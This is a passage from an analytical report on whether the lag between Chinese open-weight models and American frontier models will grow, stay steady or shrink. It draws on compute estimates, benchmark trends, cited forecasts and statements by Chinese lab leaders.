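A tenfold gap in compute gives a lag of five months, and each doubling of the gap adds 3.3 months. If American labs managed to block distillation, Chinese labs could lose half of the 3.5-fold advantage, which would also add 3.3 months. So even large changes in compute would move the lag by only months.

### The case for a growing lag

In April 2026 Epoch AI thought the lag was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years and might widen. American labs will soon have data centres that each cost tens of billions of dollars and contain millions of chips. Export controls and weak domestic chip production keep Chinese labs from building the same. More efficient methods don't make up for this, because American labs can adopt them too.

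So far, however, the compute gap has been fairly stable. In an April 2025 commentary for RAND, Lennart Heim put the US share of AI computing capacity at 77% and China's at 12%, a ratio of 6.4 to 1. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, or 7.2 to 1. The two counts use different methods, so the small rise may not be real. Epoch AI found that the gap between the largest American and Chinese training runs had widened somewhat, but it guessed that the overall compute gap had hardly changed and that this was why the lag hadn't either. Its forecast of a wider gap therefore depends mostly on data centres that were still under construction.

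Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) also predicts that the closed American labs will pull clearly ahead, but for a different reason. It argues that RL increasingly benefits from feedback from people who use agents in their jobs, and that American labs have more of those users. It predicts that Chinese open-weight labs will have trouble raising money, perhaps from late 2026, and that this will affect their models three to nine months later. However, the trouble reported by December was mostly a shortage of chips, and DeepSeek had raised $7.4 billion in June.

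The newest evidence for a growing lag is Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in November. Fable 5 had scored 160 in June, so the frontier made a normal year's progress in five months. scaling01's trend line for Moonshot's models rises by 13.8 points a year. On that line, Moonshot would reach 174 in December 2027, about a year after Anthropic, compared with a lag of less than nine months behind Anthropic's Mythos Preview. One unusually good model may not change the long-term trend, but Chinese labs will have to speed up to stay as close to Fable 5.2 as they were to earlier models.

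### Compute outside the main training run

Heim compares AI chips to production lines in a factory. A company with few lines can still make one excellent product, but it can't make as many products or try out as many new ones. Similarly, a lab with a tenth of the compute can concentrate on one strong model, but it will have too little left for everything else.

Much of the compute that Chinese labs lack would go to experiments. Epoch AI found that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Those two labs devote a large share of their compute to experiments, and if Anthropic devotes the same share, it can run more than ten times as many as both of them together. Comparisons of training runs, such as the one between GPT-5 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, leave out the compute used for experiments, although the models benefit from what the experiments find.

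Chinese labs get some of these findings without funding the research themselves, by reading papers and studying American models. Epoch AI cites a study in which a company's market value rose by 2 to 3% when other firms working on similar technology raised their research spending by 10%. Market value is a crude measure of what a lab learns from its rivals, but the result suggests that a company can replace only part of its own research by following others.

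#### Serving users

Moonshot priced Kimi K3 at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, under a third of what Anthropic charged for Fable 5. Within days, it had to pause new subscriptions. K3 was also slower than Fable 5, generating 33 tokens a second compared with 73, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets* (Taboga, 2026).

Its successor, K3.1 Pro, costs $2 and $10 and generates 77 tokens a second, according to Artificial Analysis. But Moonshot still seems to be short of capacity. 虎嗅网's *KIMI之殇* (2026) describes subscribers who used up most of their allowance on a few complex tasks. One developer calculated from 49 requests that the old subscription provided 1.94 times as much usage as the new one, though other users' results may differ.

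The same article puts China's total use at about 500 trillion tokens a day in June 2026, nearly four times as much as six months earlier. If the average token used 10 billion active parameters, processing the day's tokens would take 2 × 10 billion × 500 trillion, or 10²⁵ FLOP, about as much as V4-Pro's entire pre-training. The real figure could be well below this, because servers can reuse stored results when the same text comes in again.

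The lag may be short partly because Chinese labs had few customers and could use a larger share of their chips for training. They lose that advantage as their models become popular, although American labs still have more users to serve. Customers also bring in money, but it helps only if a lab can use it to buy or rent more chips.

#### AI-assisted research

Labs now use their own models to write code, run experiments and look for better training methods. American labs have better models for this work and enough chips to run many more copies of them. They can also use a model before the public sees it, as Anthropic's staff did with Mythos Preview. In April, Epoch AI thought the effect was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding as soaring.

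The lag could then grow even if the compute gap stayed at ten to one. Suppose American labs' algorithms improved 4.5-fold a year instead of threefold, while Chinese labs' stayed at threefold. Dividing the ten-to-one gap by the 3.5-fold Chinese advantage, American labs now have about 2.9 times as much effective compute. After two years they would have 2.9 × 1.5², or about 6.4 times as much. The lag would have grown from five months to nearly eight, and each month would represent more progress than it does today.

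The example exaggerates the difference, because Chinese labs also use AI in their research. Moonshot, for instance, used an early version of K3. New ideas also leak to other labs, whether people or AI models found them. But if AI models make ideas plentiful, the chips needed to test them will become scarcer, which again favours the labs with more chips.

### The case for a steady lag

In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) estimated that open models were about six months behind and thought a lag of six to nine months was by far the most likely future. Most measurements since then have put the lag slightly lower, at three to six months, though CAISI's estimate of eight months for V4-Pro fits the forecast. On the ECI, Chinese models have stayed between 4 and 14 months behind since 2023.

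A steady lag is plausible because following takes fewer resources than leading, but this advantage shrinks as the follower gets closer. A lab that is a year behind can copy many methods that others have already tested and train on the answers of much stronger models, while a lab that is one month behind has little left to copy. This tends to keep the lag within a range, since progress is easier for a lab that is further behind.

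Another possible reason, Lambert suggests, is that performance rises with the logarithm of compute. If every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, a lab with ten times as much compute as its rival stays the same number of points ahead, however large both budgets become. scaling01's trend lines roughly fit this. Moonshot gained 13.8 ECI points a year, OpenAI 14.3 and Zhipu 16.2. Anthropic is the exception, gaining 18 points a year even with Mythos Preview excluded.

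A short-term change in the gap is easy to mistake for a trend. Before K3.1 Pro came out in October, the best open model was 12 points behind the best closed one on the Artificial Analysis index. 佘宗明, a commentator on the portal 凤凰网, reported that K3.1 Pro would cut the gap to 3 points. By 4 December it was back to 11 or 12, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Artificial Analysis revises its index from time to time, which may explain part of the change, but American labs had also released stronger models by then.

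The lag has been steady since 2023 but may not be in 2027, because three conditions have changed. For much of that time, RL took little compute, Chinese companies could rent advanced chips abroad, and American labs did less to prevent distillation.

### The case for a shrinking lag

In the comparison by Cloutier and colleagues, the time open models needed to catch up roughly halved with each era, from about 17 months to 8.5 and then 4.8. If that continued, open models would catch the first model of the next era in about 2.4 months.

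But by the time open models caught up with the first closed model of an era, closed labs had released better ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, instead compares open models with the closed frontier as it advances. For each open model, he finds when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time.

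| Open model | Weights released | Days behind the closed frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 |

These lags don't halve. Llama 3.1 ended the 17-month wait in the first era, yet it was only 71 days behind the frontier when it came out. It scored 86 on Cloutier and colleagues' combined measure for that era, well above GPT-3.5 Turbo's 75.7.

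Their own data on release dates support the same conclusion, because open labs have become much faster but closed labs have too. The leading closed labs released a new model every 213 days on average in the first era, 120 days in the second and 51 days in the third. In the time open models needed to catch up, closed labs therefore made about 2.4 releases in the first era, 2.2 in the second and 2.9 in the third.

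Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) has better evidence for a shrinking lag. It uses data from METR, an organization that measures the length of the tasks, in hours of human work, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. That length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. Closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long, which puts them 4.4 months ahead. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, around the summer of 2027.

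That date depends on a small difference between two trends, each fitted to a limited number of models. METR's tasks are also mostly about software, where Chinese labs are strongest. scaling01 found something similar on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives a lot of weight to coding and agents. Moonshot and Zhipu have improved faster than American labs on that index since about the autumn of 2025. If the trends continued, Chinese models would take the lead there in late 2027 but would never catch up on the ECI. The lag may therefore be shrinking for coding and office work while it holds or grows in other subjects.

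### What Chinese lab leaders expect

Leaders of Chinese labs have mostly been less optimistic than outside commentators. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, leading researchers gave a Chinese company a less than 20% chance of overtaking OpenAI or Google DeepMind within three to five years, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). One of them called even that figure highly optimistic.

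Lin Junyang (Justin Lin), who then led Alibaba's Qwen team, said American labs had 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese labs. He said the American labs were putting huge amounts of it into next-generation research, while Chinese labs were "stretched to the limit just from meeting daily demand."

Tang Jie, co-founder and chief scientist of Zhipu, thought the gap might be widening because American companies had many unreleased models. His view soon gained some support, because Anthropic had used Mythos Preview before launching it.

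Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist and a former OpenAI researcher, was more hopeful. He thought the world's leading AI company in three to five years could be Chinese, and pointed to how quickly China had scaled up its electric car industry. But he said this would require better chips and more willingness to take risks on new ideas.

Liang Wenfeng believed that DeepSeek lacked chips rather than money. The company has now raised billions, which will test that view. If he was right, the money will shorten DeepSeek's lag only to the extent that the company can use it to buy computing power.

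These statements aren't neutral, because lab leaders who want state support or more chips have a reason to stress how far behind they are, and those raising money have a reason to play it down. Still, it is notable that people who sell Chinese models said publicly that they would probably not take the lead.

### How earlier forecasts have done

Heim predicted in April 2025 that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, but on the ECI they didn't overtake even OpenAI's o3, which was already out when he wrote. RL budgets grew as quickly as Dario Amodei forecast in January 2025, but Chinese labs stayed close, contrary to his forecast.

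After K3's launch in July 2026, analysts thought it could narrow the gap within "weeks" (Shen, 2026, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). Within days, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which took first place on the Artificial Analysis index, and by October the best open model was 12 points behind.

scaling01 made the most precise forecasts, shortly after K3's launch. The main one is that Moonshot will match Mythos Preview, with an estimated ECI of 161, around 23 December 2026. The 90% range runs from 7 November to 22 February. For Zhipu the central date is 31 December.

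Raschka's data suggest that Moonshot may already have done it. In those data, K3.1 Pro scored higher than every public closed model released before Fable 5.1. That includes Fable 5, which has an ECI of 160 and is about as capable as Mythos Preview. Moonshot passed it in the autumn, well before the central date. But the forecast is about the ECI, where K3 was three to four months further behind than on the main Artificial Analysis index, so only an ECI score can settle it. Even with an ECI of 161, Moonshot would be 13 points behind Fable 5.2.

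Another of scaling01's predictions was that nobody would talk about Chinese labs catching up once Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 were out. That prediction has already failed, at least on the Artificial Analysis index. Both models came out in September, and K3.1 Pro scored two points higher than either in October. scaling01 also calculated that Moonshot would overtake Anthropic on that index in February 2027 if the trends held. That now looks unlikely, because K3.1 Pro was 11 or 12 points behind the leaders in December.

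### What would change the forecast

American chip policy could lengthen or shorten the lag. In Rhodium Group's scenarios, strict enforcement nearly doubles the national compute gap in 2027. If the gap between the leading developers grew in the same proportion, the lag would lengthen by about three months. If Washington instead sold China access to American compute and Chinese chip production grew fast, the national gap would fall by more than half between 2027 and 2030. That would shorten the lag by about four months and nearly close it. Anthropic, which has long supported export controls, likewise argues in an essay with two scenarios for 2028 that America will keep its lead if it doesn't make it easier for China to catch up.

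The November rule on rented chips could affect the lag sooner. A lab falls further behind between releases, so its average lag equals its lag at launch plus half the time to its next model. If Moonshot lost its rented chips and took a year between major models instead of six months, its average lag would rise by three months, even if each model were just as close to the frontier at launch. Smaller updates such as K3.1 Pro would offset part of that increase.

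Huawei could offset some of the loss. DeepSeek reportedly plans to deploy at least 160,000 Ascend chips. If they are from the 950 series, they would have the capacity of about 32,000 B300s and nearly double DeepSeek's compute. That would cut its lag by about three months if American labs added no compute. If American labs' compute grew fourfold while the chips were being installed, DeepSeek would still fall further behind.

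Delays at American labs could shorten the lag too. On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. If every American lab stopped for that long and Chinese labs carried on, the lag would shrink by about six weeks. But OpenAI and Google haven't stopped, and Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

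Two other decisions by Anthropic may matter more. It will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which slightly reduces its advantage in AI-assisted research. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. While the pause lasts, the best public models will improve more slowly than the company's internal ones. Chinese labs would then appear to catch up on every public index, even if the real lag were growing.

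Some commentators suspect that American labs already hold back finished models and release them when a competitor gets close. Taboga points out that the quick response to K3 is consistent with this, but that no public evidence confirms it. The labs could have been about to release those models anyway, since a new one came out about every seven weeks.
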